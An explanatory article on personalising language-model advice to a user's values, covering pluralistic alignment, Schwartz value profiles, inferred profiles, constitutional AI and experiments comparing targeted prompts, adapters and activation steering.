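# Steering a Language Model by a User's Values and Chosen Principles

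## What does it mean to steer one model by a user's values?

Steering a language model by a user's values means giving it a description of what that user cares about most, so that its answers reflect the user's priorities. Another user supplies a different description and gets different answers from the same model, which does not need to be retrained. This is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, and it concerns what a system should do when people's values differ.

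In a hypothetical example, two people each ask a model whether to quit a secure job and move home to look after a parent who can no longer live alone. The first person puts devotion to family above nearly everything and cares little about status. A fitting answer would lean towards going and would mostly discuss how to do it: whether the employer offers unpaid leave, how many months the savings would cover, and which sibling could share the work. The second person ranks success and financial safety highest, with family somewhere in the middle. A fitting answer for them would lean towards staying, using the salary to pay for good care, and setting a date to reconsider. Both answers use the same facts about the parent's health and the price of care, but a different consideration decides each one.

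An answer can fit a person's values without telling that person what they want to hear. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) want the priorities in the answer to match those in the user's profile. They say explicitly that they do not aim to predict what a user would choose, or to agree with the choice as often as possible.

### Why an unsteered model leans the same way for everyone

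A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how an unfinished piece of text continues. The text it continues is called the prompt. In a chat product, the prompt usually includes a part that the user never sees, the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments used the same network with three versions of a system prompt. The basic version tells the model to act as a practical adviser, take a clear side and answer in two to four sentences. A second version adds the user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity. A third adds and defines the values that matter most to the user for the question at hand, and those that matter less.

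Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that skill at predicting text does not make a model useful or safe. Developers therefore add further training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people mark the better answer in each of many pairs. A separate reward model learns from these marks to score answers, and the developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The result is a single policy, meaning one fixed rule for turning a prompt into an answer.

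A little arithmetic shows what happens to disagreement along the way. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ to the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the advice to stay in a job and 40 prefer the advice to leave. The best fit sets the score of "stay" above the score of "leave" by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The 40 raters who prefer "leave" narrow this gap, but the score r doesn't depend on who is asking. Training the model to score well on r therefore pushes it towards "stay" for everybody, including those 40.

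Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that this treats human variation as noise rather than information. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, go further and argue that a model fitted to average preference may suit "no one in particular". In their example, which is close to the one above, a statistical consensus on a conflict between family and career can favour individual autonomy over the norms of more collectivist users.

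Some measurements support the worry. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with real people's answers, before and after the models had alignment training. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions of answers are identical. After training, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. It rose in nearly every comparison. The models are now old and the test measures the spread of their answers, so it does not settle whether a model with a narrow range of answers can still follow a user who states other priorities.

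### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralistic model. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) On the question about the parent, it would present resigning, cutting hours, paying for care and any other answer that a substantial part of the population would defend. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of that population would resign, it recommends resigning about 30% of the time.

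Each has its uses. Distributional pluralism is what a researcher needs to simulate a survey, but it would serve the worried son or daughter badly, since the advice would amount to a draw from other people's opinions. Overton pluralism informs them and leaves all the weighing to them. Value steering aims at the steerable kind, which Sorensen and colleagues define as follows. Let x be a query and A a set of attributes, such as values, schools of thought or cultures. A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for any x and any attribute a in A,

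M(x, a) yields a response y that faithfully reflects a,

where "faithfully reflects" means that y is consistent with a or follows from it. An element of A may itself be a set of attributes, so a whole value profile can take the place of a.

Whether a model is steerable depends on which values are in A. A model might follow a request to put family first but ignore a request to put power first, so it would be steerable with respect to a list containing only the first value but not a list containing both. The phrase "consistent with, or follows from" can also allow more than one answer. A strict ethical theory may leave only one faithful answer to a dilemma, as the paper notes, whereas members of a population will often disagree. A value profile probably falls somewhere in between, ruling out some advice about the parent but allowing several versions of the rest.

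A change in the answer does not prove that the steering worked. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish movement from fidelity. When the target is a group whose opinions are on record, they propose measuring how far the unsteered and steered models' answers are from the group's real answers, then subtracting the steered model's distance from the unsteered model's. A positive result means that steering moved the model closer to the group. Values have no such record of correct answers, so researchers have to find other evidence. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how models take on organisations' decision policies, likewise distinguishes adopting a policy from mimicking its surface outputs. A model steered to value family could use the word "family" throughout its reply and still make the same recommendation as it would without steering.

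Sorensen and colleagues raise two concerns about their own idea. Somebody has to decide which attributes are acceptable (they would consider excluding hate speech, for example), and that choice can be subjective or arbitrary. Attributes that are too broad also invite stereotypes. For example, the instruction "Answer as a conservative would" ignores how much conservatives differ from one another.

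### Values are not preferences, demographics or style

The second caution is a reason to steer by values, but only if "values" has a definite meaning, which it often lacks in alignment research. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in their place. Classifying the papers took judgement, and pairs of readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and 86% on whether it relied on preferences. Even allowing for a lot of error, both practices are widespread.

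In this literature, a preference is a choice between particular things. Someone marks answer A as better than answer B, and the mark depends on the question and the two answers offered, but does not record the reason. Two people may both prefer the advice to resign, one out of duty to the parent and the other because the job is boring, and then prefer different answers to the next question. Values are more general. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory much of this research uses, lists six features of values, including that they are desirable goals, that they apply across situations while attitudes and norms attach to specific ones, and that each person holds them in an order of importance (Schwartz, 2022). The order matters most because almost any action serves some values at the expense of others. If the order is as stable as Schwartz holds, a system given that order can respond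 usefully to a question the user has never asked before.

Demographic facts are a poor substitute for knowing a user's values. They identify a group but, as Wu and Bodhwani observe, do not explain why any particular member holds their beliefs. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, yet the average priorities of most societal groups follow a similar order. Much of the variation that matters to an adviser is therefore within groups.

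Style is easier to distinguish from values. Tone, length and vocabulary change how advice sounds, but a curt reply and a warm one can both recommend staying in the job.

### The Schwartz values

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. The original 1992 theory had ten values. The 2012 version divides the same range into 19, which fall into four higher-order groups.

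| Group | What it emphasises | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | New ideas, actions and experiences | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | One's own interests | Achievement, power over people, power through resources, face (public image) |
| Conservation | Order, self-restriction, avoiding change | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity, humility |
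| Self-transcendence | The interests of others | Caring for one's own circle, being dependable within it, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance |

The theory arranges these values in a circle, placing two values close together mainly when a person can pursue both in a single act. Defying authority, for instance, serves both self-direction and stimulation, so those two are neighbours, but it conflicts with conformity, which is therefore on the far side. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The boundaries are not sharp. Hedonism shares something with both openness and self-enhancement, humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence, and Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel whose divisions are partly a matter of convenience.

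Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect that steering an answer towards one value on the circle will also move it towards that value's neighbours and away from its opposites. They count this as an advantage, but the user may not want the neighbouring values as well. The circle also describes only a tendency. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the values directly opposite each other are not necessarily the ones in sharpest conflict. In the case of the ailing parent, caring and achievement conflict, as the circle predicts. But personal security is a reason to keep the job, while tradition, which includes family tradition, may well be a reason to leave it, even though both values belong to the same group.

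The 2012 study tested the theory on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. It could distinguish the 19 values and largely confirmed their predicted order, but these were convenience samples, many of them students. Work on earlier versions covers more than 80 countries, although *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes the results from Chinese samples as inconsistent. Smart and colleagues object more fundamentally that the theory is too individualistic and too fixed, and point to ethnographic work in which values take their meaning from the situation. If they are right, a profile that a user fills in once will sometimes misdescribe that user. The steering method would still work, since a designer could use another well-defined list of values, but the claim that one profile serves for every question would be weaker.

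Conflicts between values turn up in ordinary use. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model classify 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those (25%, with a margin of error from 17% to 35%) involved central values from different groups of the circle. They call the estimate conservative because they left out later messages and requests other than advice. But they also count values from adjacent groups as a conflict, and adjacent groups are often compatible.

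### Principles in place of a profile

Someone can tell a model what they care about by ranking 19 abstract values or by writing principles, such as "tell me how a choice could harm my family before you tell me how it could harm my career". AI developers call a list of such principles a constitution, and they first used constitutions to train models meant for all users.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without needing people to label harmful answers, and they used only about ten principles, written in ordinary language. In the first stage of training, the researchers took a model that would help with anything and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. They then had the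 model criticise its answer against one principle and rewrite it. In the wifi case, the model first recommended an app, then criticised that answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise against getting into the wifi at all. After several rounds, each with a principle drawn at random, the researchers trained a model on the final versions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better satisfied a principle. These choices replaced human judgements of harm in training the reward model, but the researchers still used human judgements of helpfulness.

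The researchers said they chose the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". They thought that a wider set of people should rework the principles, and that the principles should vary with the model's use and location. They did not mention variation from one person to the next in that discussion. Anthropic has since continued to use a common text. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained the reasons behind the principles at length and conceded that the model's outputs might not always live up to them. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to produce training data and rank responses, and that the document contains hard constraints such as a ban on help with bioweapons.

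In the notation of the earlier definition, a company constitution shapes *M* itself and is the same for every user. A *personal constitution* goes in the place of *a*. The user selects, writes or approves its principles, or a system derives them from the user's choices, and they apply only to the model's answers to that user.

### Where a user's values can enter

Whether they take the form of a profile or a list of principles, a user's values can reach the answer at four points.

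The simplest way to steer a model by a user's values is to put the user's profile or principles in the prompt, before the question. To serve a different user, the system only has to change that text.

In a review step, the model or a second one checks a draft of the answer against the user's principles and revises it. This is the loop of criticism and revision from constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues used that loop to make training data, but here it runs while the user waits and produces the answer itself.

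Developers can also build values into trained weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. They may train one model to accept a set of value weights, numbers that set how much each value should count, and to answer accordingly. Or they may train small add-ons. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one for each of the 19 values and left the underlying model unchanged. Either way, the training happens once, and a new user needs only a new setting.

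The last place to intervene is the model's internal activity as it generates text. At each step, the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers. In activation steering, researchers find a direction in those numbers that separates text expressing a value from text that does not. They then add a small amount of that direction to the numbers as the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights.

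A designer can combine these methods. Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired a value prompt with their add-ons and, separately, with activation steering. Add-ons and activation steering require access to the inside of the network, so they tested only prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model that they could reach only through its public interface.

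## How does a system find out what a user values?

All four routes begin with a description of the user's values. Users could write this themselves, but many have never put their values into words, and their descriptions would be hard to compare. A designer can instead use a questionnaire, judgments the user has already made, or demographic facts such as age and country.

### Asking with a questionnaire

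Researchers measure the 19 Schwartz values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 items, three for each value, and each item describes an imaginary person in one sentence. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives an example for the protection of nature: "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar the person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that nine in ten people finish in four to eight minutes.

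None of the questionnaire's items uses the word "values". Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* that people may not have articulated their values but find it natural to compare themselves with others. Only two of the scale's six points express dissimilarity, because people tend to think they ought to find values important and so need finer distinctions at the upper end.

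Scoring takes two steps. The scorer averages the three ratings for each value v to get a raw score, s_v, and then subtracts m, the respondent's average over all 57 items:

centred score for v = s_v − m

The numbers below are invented. Marta is the person from the earlier example who puts family first, and Joel is the one who puts success and financial safety first. Marta's 57 ratings average 4.0. Joel rates nearly everything highly and averages 5.2.

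| Value | Marta's ratings | Average | Centred | Joel's ratings | Average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for one's own circle | 5, 6, 4 | 5.00 | +1.00 | 5, 4, 6 | 5.00 | −0.20 |
| Personal security | 4, 5, 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 6, 5, 6 | 5.67 | +0.47 |
| Achievement | 3, 2, 4 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | +0.80 |

Marta and Joel have the same raw score for caring, so a model given only raw scores would treat family as equally important to both. After centring, caring is a full point above Marta's average rating and slightly below Joel's. The 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so nobody can score high on everything.

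Schwartz supports centring because people use rating scales differently and because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, reply that a person's average rating can be meaningful. Someone who rates every value low may be less guided by values than someone who rates them all highly, and centring erases that difference. For example, a 3 from a respondent who averages 2 and a 6 from a respondent who averages 5 both become +1. Advice on a dilemma like Marta's probably depends more on the order of her values than on their overall level, which favours centring.

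The questionnaire measures some values more reliably than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They used Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people answer the items for a value more consistently, and accepted anything above 0.60 for a three-item scale. Fifteen of the 19 values met this threshold in at least 41 groups, but achievement met it in only 27, personal security in 16 and humility in 4. Joel's two most important values are therefore among the four that the questionnaire measures least reliably. The four higher-order groups of values met a stricter threshold of 0.70 in all 49 cultural groups, so a system can trust a user's scores for these broad groups more than the scores for individual values. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports consistent measurement of all 19 values among 9,590 participants in China,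 where earlier results were inconsistent.

A high score may also do little to distinguish a user from other people. In the median cultural group, caring for one's own circle averaged 0.79 above people's own means, while power over people averaged 1.40 below. Marta's +1.00 for caring is close to that norm, so her −1.00 for achievement, where the median is +0.08, is much more distinctive. Schwartz and Cieciuch offer these figures only as a rough guide, since most of the samples were convenience samples and the groups may not use the scale in the same way. Still, if profiles list only the top few values, many users could have nearly the same profile.

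The questionnaire's items don't specify a setting. Schwartz accepts that people's priorities at work or with family may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can change the instructions to ask about one setting. That partly answers the complaint that values depend on the situation, but the user has to fill in the questionnaire again for each setting.

Shorter questionnaires save time but are less reliable. Schwartz's 21-item version takes two to five minutes, but its average reliability across the ten original values is 0.57, against 0.77 for the 57-item version. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describes scales with 10 and 20 items. A system can also choose each question based on the previous answers, as a method called VISTA does.

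### Inferring values from past judgments

A person's past ratings of comments, opinions or chatbot answers are evidence of what they value. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could turn such ratings into a written profile. They built an autoencoder, a system in which an encoder compresses data and a decoder tries to recover useful information from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is a list of values in ordinary English.

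The researchers first divided each person's ratings at random into two sets. They gave one set to the encoder, a language model, and prompted it to list values or beliefs the person might hold. The prompt allowed speculation but asked for general beliefs that could apply to other situations. The decoder then received this list and an item from the other set, and assigned a probability to each possible rating. It did not receive the first set of ratings, so it could learn about the person only from the list.

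The team trained only the decoder, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They used existing models as encoders, partly to keep the profiles understandable. Training the encoder and decoder together could have rewarded wording that helped the decoder but misled a human reader.

To measure how much a profile helps, the researchers used the decoder's loss on the held-out ratings. If the decoder gave probability p to the rating that the person actually chose, the loss is −ln p. A probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 20% gives 1.61. They trained one decoder with the profile and another with no information about the rater, and compared their average losses:

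usable information = average loss with no information − average loss with the profile

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The word "usable" matters, because the measure counts only what this kind of decoder can exploit, and a better model might get more from the same text. The team repeated the procedure with demographic facts and with the raw ratings, which they call examples. Since the encoder wrote each profile from those examples, they could also calculate how much survived the compression:

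information preserved = usable information in the profile / usable information in the examples

On a survey of American political opinions, the decoder's average loss was 0.987 nats with no information about the person, 0.870 with a profile and 0.829 with up to 32 examples. The profile reduced the loss by 0.117 nats and the examples reduced it by 0.158, so the profile preserved 74% of the information the examples provided. The geometric mean probability the decoder gave to the person's real answer was about 37% with no information, 42% with the profile and 44% with the examples. The predictions improved, but the decoder was still far from reliably predicting any one person's answers.

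The experiment covered six datasets in which people chose from a fixed set of ratings. In each of five runs, the researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so it could not do well by memorising particular people. The main findings are based on the four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings. The table shows the usable information, in nats, for profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest encoder overall.

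| Dataset | All demographics | Text profile | Examples | Preserved by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US political opinions) | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar (hate speech) | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES (toxicity) | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | No data | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Examples outperformed profiles on all four datasets, and profiles outperformed demographics on every large dataset that included demographics, except the opinion survey. Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a single value, right or duty, together with its implications for many actions, so the 94% for that dataset should be considered separately from the 71% to 76% for human raters.

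In ValuePrism, each "rater" has a known true description, which held 0.358 nats of information, more than 32 examples did. An accurate statement of a value can thus be more informative than a long record of judgments. This is a reason to ask users directly as well as study their history, though the result may not carry over to real people, who hold many values at once.

The quality of the encoder also matters. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller Gemma models led to worse predictions than using no profile. These models are old, and newer encoders may well do better, but a fluent list of values can still be wrong.

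Sorensen and colleagues also asked whether each person needs a separate profile. They took 100 profiles as candidates, measured how well each predicted every rater's answers, and searched for the small set that predicted best when each rater was matched to the closest profile. Two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA (56% in the paper's detailed results). Eight profiles predicted answers on these datasets about as well as individual profiles did. On the other two large datasets, two profiles preserved none of the usable information and eight preserved less than half. A few types of people may be enough for a narrow question such as how much rudeness someone tolerates, but an adviser faces a much wider range of questions.

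These results all concern predicting ratings. A profile that helps a decoder guess which comments someone finds toxic may not help a model write good advice for that person. Two smaller tests come closer to that task, and neither is encouraging. In one, researchers tried to predict the reasons people in Britain wrote for their opinions, and profiles did not help significantly. The researchers suggest that personal writing style may have obscured the effect of people's values, or that the dataset was too small. In the other, researchers predicted which chatbot answers people would choose. Accuracy rose from 56.6% with no information to 60.4% with a profile, and each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points.

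### Demographic facts as a substitute

A service may already know a user's age, gender and country, but such demographics predict values poorly. For the hate-speech ratings, 18 facts about each rater raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 70.7%, while a text profile raised it to 74.8%. For toxicity, adding demographics did not improve accuracy.

The opinion survey looks like an exception because its demographic facts include political ideology and party. People who report that they are conservative have already described some of their values. Ideology alone supplied 0.091 nats of usable information and party 0.069, whereas race, sex, income and education each supplied no more than 0.004. Without answers like ideology and party, there is little case for using demographics. A profile and demographics can still complement each other, and on this survey the two together held as much usable information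 as the examples.

Earlier work on different data had more mixed results. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used World Values Survey answers from more than 93,000 people. They converted the answers into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death", showed a model some of a person's statements, and had it choose that person's answers to 39 other questions. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 54.8% with no information, 60.3% with demographics alone, 60.6% with 50 value statements and 63.5% with 200. Adding demographics to the value statements did not improve the results by a statistically significant amount.

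Jiang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that demographics cannot approximate an individual's values. GPT-4o predicted answers about as well from demographics as from 50 statements, and when the answer options were more finely graded, it did better from demographics than from 200 statements (40.7% to 35.6%). But these scores depend on GPT-4o's limits as much as on how informative demographics are, because it evidently missed a lot of the information in the statements. On the coarser options, a much smaller model that the team trained on the survey scored 74.7% from 200 statements, and always choosing the most common answer worldwide would have scored 65.0%.

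The 2025 experiments avoid much of this problem because the researchers trained a decoder for each kind of information. In these experiments, four shared profiles predicted political opinions better than a grouping by ideology, and hate-speech ratings better than a grouping by religiosity. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, calls the shared profiles "far more predictive" than demographic groupings of the same size. Taylor Sorensen is an author of all three works, so they are not fully independent, although their data and methods differ. Together they indicate that demographics are a poor substitute for values in most of these tasks, with stated politics as the main exception.

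### What a readable profile allows, and what it loses

A list of past ratings predicts better than a written profile, but few users could tell from it what a system has concluded about them. A profile makes that possible, provided the decoder interprets its words as a reader would. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by picking pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions for the same item and having a Gemini model match each profile to its prediction. In one pair, the decoder predicted that a user whose profile stressed the collective good would judge refusing a vaccine immoral, and that a user whose profile stressed individual liberty would judge it moral. Gemini matched 80% to 96% of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used the most sharply contrasting pairs and a model as the judge, so it does not establish that people would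 notice a subtle error in their own profile.

Users can also correct a readable profile by deleting a value they reject or adding one that the encoder missed, whereas they cannot change their age to get better advice. The researchers compare this to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until the two fit together. The encoder draws principles from a person's judgments, and the person then decides which of those principles to endorse. The idea is attractive, but the paper leaves open how well people feel that the profiles represent them.

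A profile that a user has endorsed may predict their ratings less accurately than the original. Some of the encoder's lines, such as "Possible political bias" and "Inconsistency in application of criteria", describe rating habits more than values. Many users would delete these lines even if they helped the decoder predict ratings. Deleting them would probably not make advice worse, since advice is meant to reflect what users care about, not reproduce their biases.

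Some errors are harder to spot because several values can explain the same judgments, and the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. Someone who approves of leaving a job to look after a parent might be moved by affection, religious tradition or a dislike of careerism, and each motive would lead to different advice on the next question. Inferred profiles can also reveal things people never meant to disclose, which is one reason the researchers suggest letting people create their own.

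The text format also loses the values' order of importance. One profile in the study includes both "Sensitivity to potential harm, even if unintentional" and "Prioritizes intention over impact", but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict. The Portrait Values Questionnaire ranks values but lacks the detail of a text profile. A system could provide both by drafting a profile from the user's past judgments and asking the user to correct and rank its lines, though Sorensen and colleagues did not test this.

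## How well does a value profile in the prompt work?

Naming a value in the prompt changes what a model writes. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) tested this with Wizard-Vicuna, an older model with 13 billion parameters. The model continued 1,000 everyday dialogues, first with a neutral instruction and then with a request to align its reply with one named value. This was repeated for ten Schwartz values, and a classifier checked whether each reply expressed the value. Replies scored higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, if they gained or kept the value. The average score rose from 0.57 to 0.83, with the largest rise for self-direction (0.39 to 0.85) and the smallest for conformity (0.44 to 0.54).

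The classifier makes many mistakes. Its F1 score was 0.66, where 1 would mean it never missed a value or detected one that wasn't there. Asking for one value at a time also avoids the main difficulty in giving advice, which is that a user holds all 19 values at once and some of them conflict on a hard question.

### Why the whole profile makes a weak prompt

An obvious solution, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh included among their baselines, is to paste the entire profile into the prompt. Their full-profile prompt sorts the 19 values into five bands by centred score, from "Strongly prioritize" (above +1.0) to "Much lower priority" (−1.0 or below). It defines every value and includes an instruction to give advice consistent with the profile. But it doesn't indicate which values bear on the question, so the model has to infer this.

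Models are not very good at applying a value profile given in the prompt. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a description of a user, a question and two possible answers, and had them pick the answer that suited the user. The full description contained about 200 statements of the user's values and four preferences about style. The best model was right just under 75% of the time with the full description, but accuracy exceeded 99% with only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only the items that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly from the relevant statements alone. Still, the extra statements lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points on these otherwise easy items.

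One description included the statement that God was not important in the user's life, yet GPT-4.1 Mini picked an answer that affirmed faith. When the researchers had it reason first, it found the statement and picked a more secular answer. Reasoning raised this model's accuracy by five or six points when it had to follow values, so newer models that routinely reason before answering may lose less accuracy. The models also put style ahead of values, by an average margin of 33 points, when the user's preferred style and values favoured different answers.

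The format of the profile matters too. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) compared a short description of one dominant value with a completed questionnaire. It measured how well seven models reproduced the links between values and behaviour found in studies of people, such as which values go with giving to charity. The average correlation with the human pattern was 0.59 for the short description and 0.42 for the questionnaire, but results varied widely between models. Qwen3-235B scored 0.56 with the description and 0.17 with the questionnaire, while GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire. These models were imitating people, not advising them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

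Users may not prefer answers that draw on information about them, even when that information is relevant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that annotators preferred answers that used stored information about the user in 38.7% of comparisons, and answers written without it in 41.9%. When the prompt pushed the model to personalise more aggressively, the preference for answers without stored information rose to 49.3%.

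### Selecting the values that bear on the question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's remedy is to select values before prompting. A language model first rates the relevance of each value v to the query: 1 if the value is central, 0.5 if it is partly relevant and 0 if it is irrelevant. The system then multiplies this rating, r, by the user's centred score for the value, u:

s_v = u_v × r_v

The system puts the two values with the highest s into the prompt as values that the person "STRONGLY values". It adds up to two relevant values with negative centred scores as lower priorities. It instructs the model to put the first list ahead of the second and not to name any of these values in its answer. If every value has a relevance of 0, as for a purely factual question, the system does not steer the model.

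Suppose Priya, another invented user, asks whether to leave a salaried job for a start-up that a former colleague is founding. Achievement and personal security are central to the question. Self-direction is only partly relevant, because she would still have a boss. Caring is also partly relevant, because her partner would have to do more of the childcare.

| Value | Priya's score (u) | Relevance (r) | s | Place in the prompt |
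|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 | Prioritise |
| Self-direction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Prioritise |
| Caring | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | Left out |
| Personal security | −0.6 | 1 | −0.60 | Lower priority |

The rule needs centred scores. If Priya's average rating is 4, her raw score is 3.4 for security and 4.9 for self-direction. Multiplying these raw scores by relevance would give 3.4 for security and 2.45 for self-direction, and the prompt would describe her as strongly valuing security, although she rates it below her average.

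The rule produces nearly opposite prompts for Marta and Joel, who face the decision about the ailing parent. If the three values in their earlier table are all central, Marta's prompt puts caring first and lists achievement as a lower priority, while Joel's puts achievement and personal security first and caring lower.

The rule has some limitations. The prompt describes Priya's self-direction (+0.9) as strongly as her achievement (+1.2), and it would describe a value at +0.1 just as strongly. If a user ranks every relevant value below their own average, those values all get negative scores and the irrelevant ones, at zero, score highest, so a designer has to restrict the choice to relevant values. The relevance ratings are also the same for everyone, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that one situation may raise different values for different people. They chose two values mainly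 because adding more than two steering vectors inside the network weakened each one, and they used the same number in the prompt to keep the comparison fair, so two may not be the best number for a prompt.

### How they tested it

The researchers took 132 pairs of values from different groups of the Schwartz circle and had language models write roughly a dozen first-person dilemmas for each pair. Both sides of a dilemma had to be defensible. After other models checked the drafts, 1,501 scenarios remained. The researchers used most of these to make the trained add-ons and steering vectors, and 132 for the final test.

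The user profiles came from 959 Americans who had completed the 57-item questionnaire. For each of the 19 values, the researchers selected eight people who scored highest on that value, choosing profiles that differed from each other as much as possible. The resulting 152 profiles cover unusual users well, but the averages do not describe a typical user. Each method answered all 132 test scenarios for every profile, giving 20,064 answers per method.

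GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer reflected each value, from 1 to 6. Its instructions were to judge the recommendation and the reasoning, and to ignore any mention of a value's name. To compare these ratings with the user's priorities, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, over the values relevant to the scenario. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's rank in the profile and its rank in the answer. Priya's order is achievement, self-direction, caring, security. If an answer expresses achievement most, followed by caring, self-direction and security, two values are each one place out. Then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. An answer with the same order as the profile scores 1, one with the reverse order scores −1, and an unrelated order scores about 0.

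The same relevance ratings select values for the prompt and determine which values count in this measure's score. If the ratings miss something that matters to the user, the prompt omits it and the score doesn't penalise the omission.

### What selection adds, and what it leaves out

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with checks on Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives the rank correlations. "Adapters" are the trained add-ons. The researchers trained each one on about 137 pairs of answers, so that the model became more likely to give the answer that expressed the value and less likely to give the other.

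| What the model received | Llama | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full profile | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 0.343 | Not tested |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 0.249 | Not tested |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | 0.478 | 0.543 | Not tested |
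| Targeted prompt and adapters | 0.522 | 0.593 | Not tested |

Demographics made essentially no difference, even though they included political affiliation, the one demographic fact that predicted survey opinions well. The full profile helped, but the targeted prompt worked better on all three models. A prompt with less information about the user can therefore work better if that information is relevant.

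Much of the advantage seems to come from the list of lower priorities. When the researchers removed that list in a smaller run on Llama, the correlation dropped from 0.363 to 0.295, almost exactly the full profile's correlation in the main experiment. The prompt apparently has to include both the top two values and the values they should outrank, which makes sense for dilemmas in which any recommendation sacrifices something.

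Combining the prompt with activation steering, which changes the network's internal activations, worked best, but the gain depended on the model. Activation steering raised the targeted prompt's correlation by 0.106 on Llama but by only 0.002 on Qwen. The researchers did less tuning for Qwen, so the second figure may understate what activation steering can do there. The results still mean that a designer should try a good prompt first.

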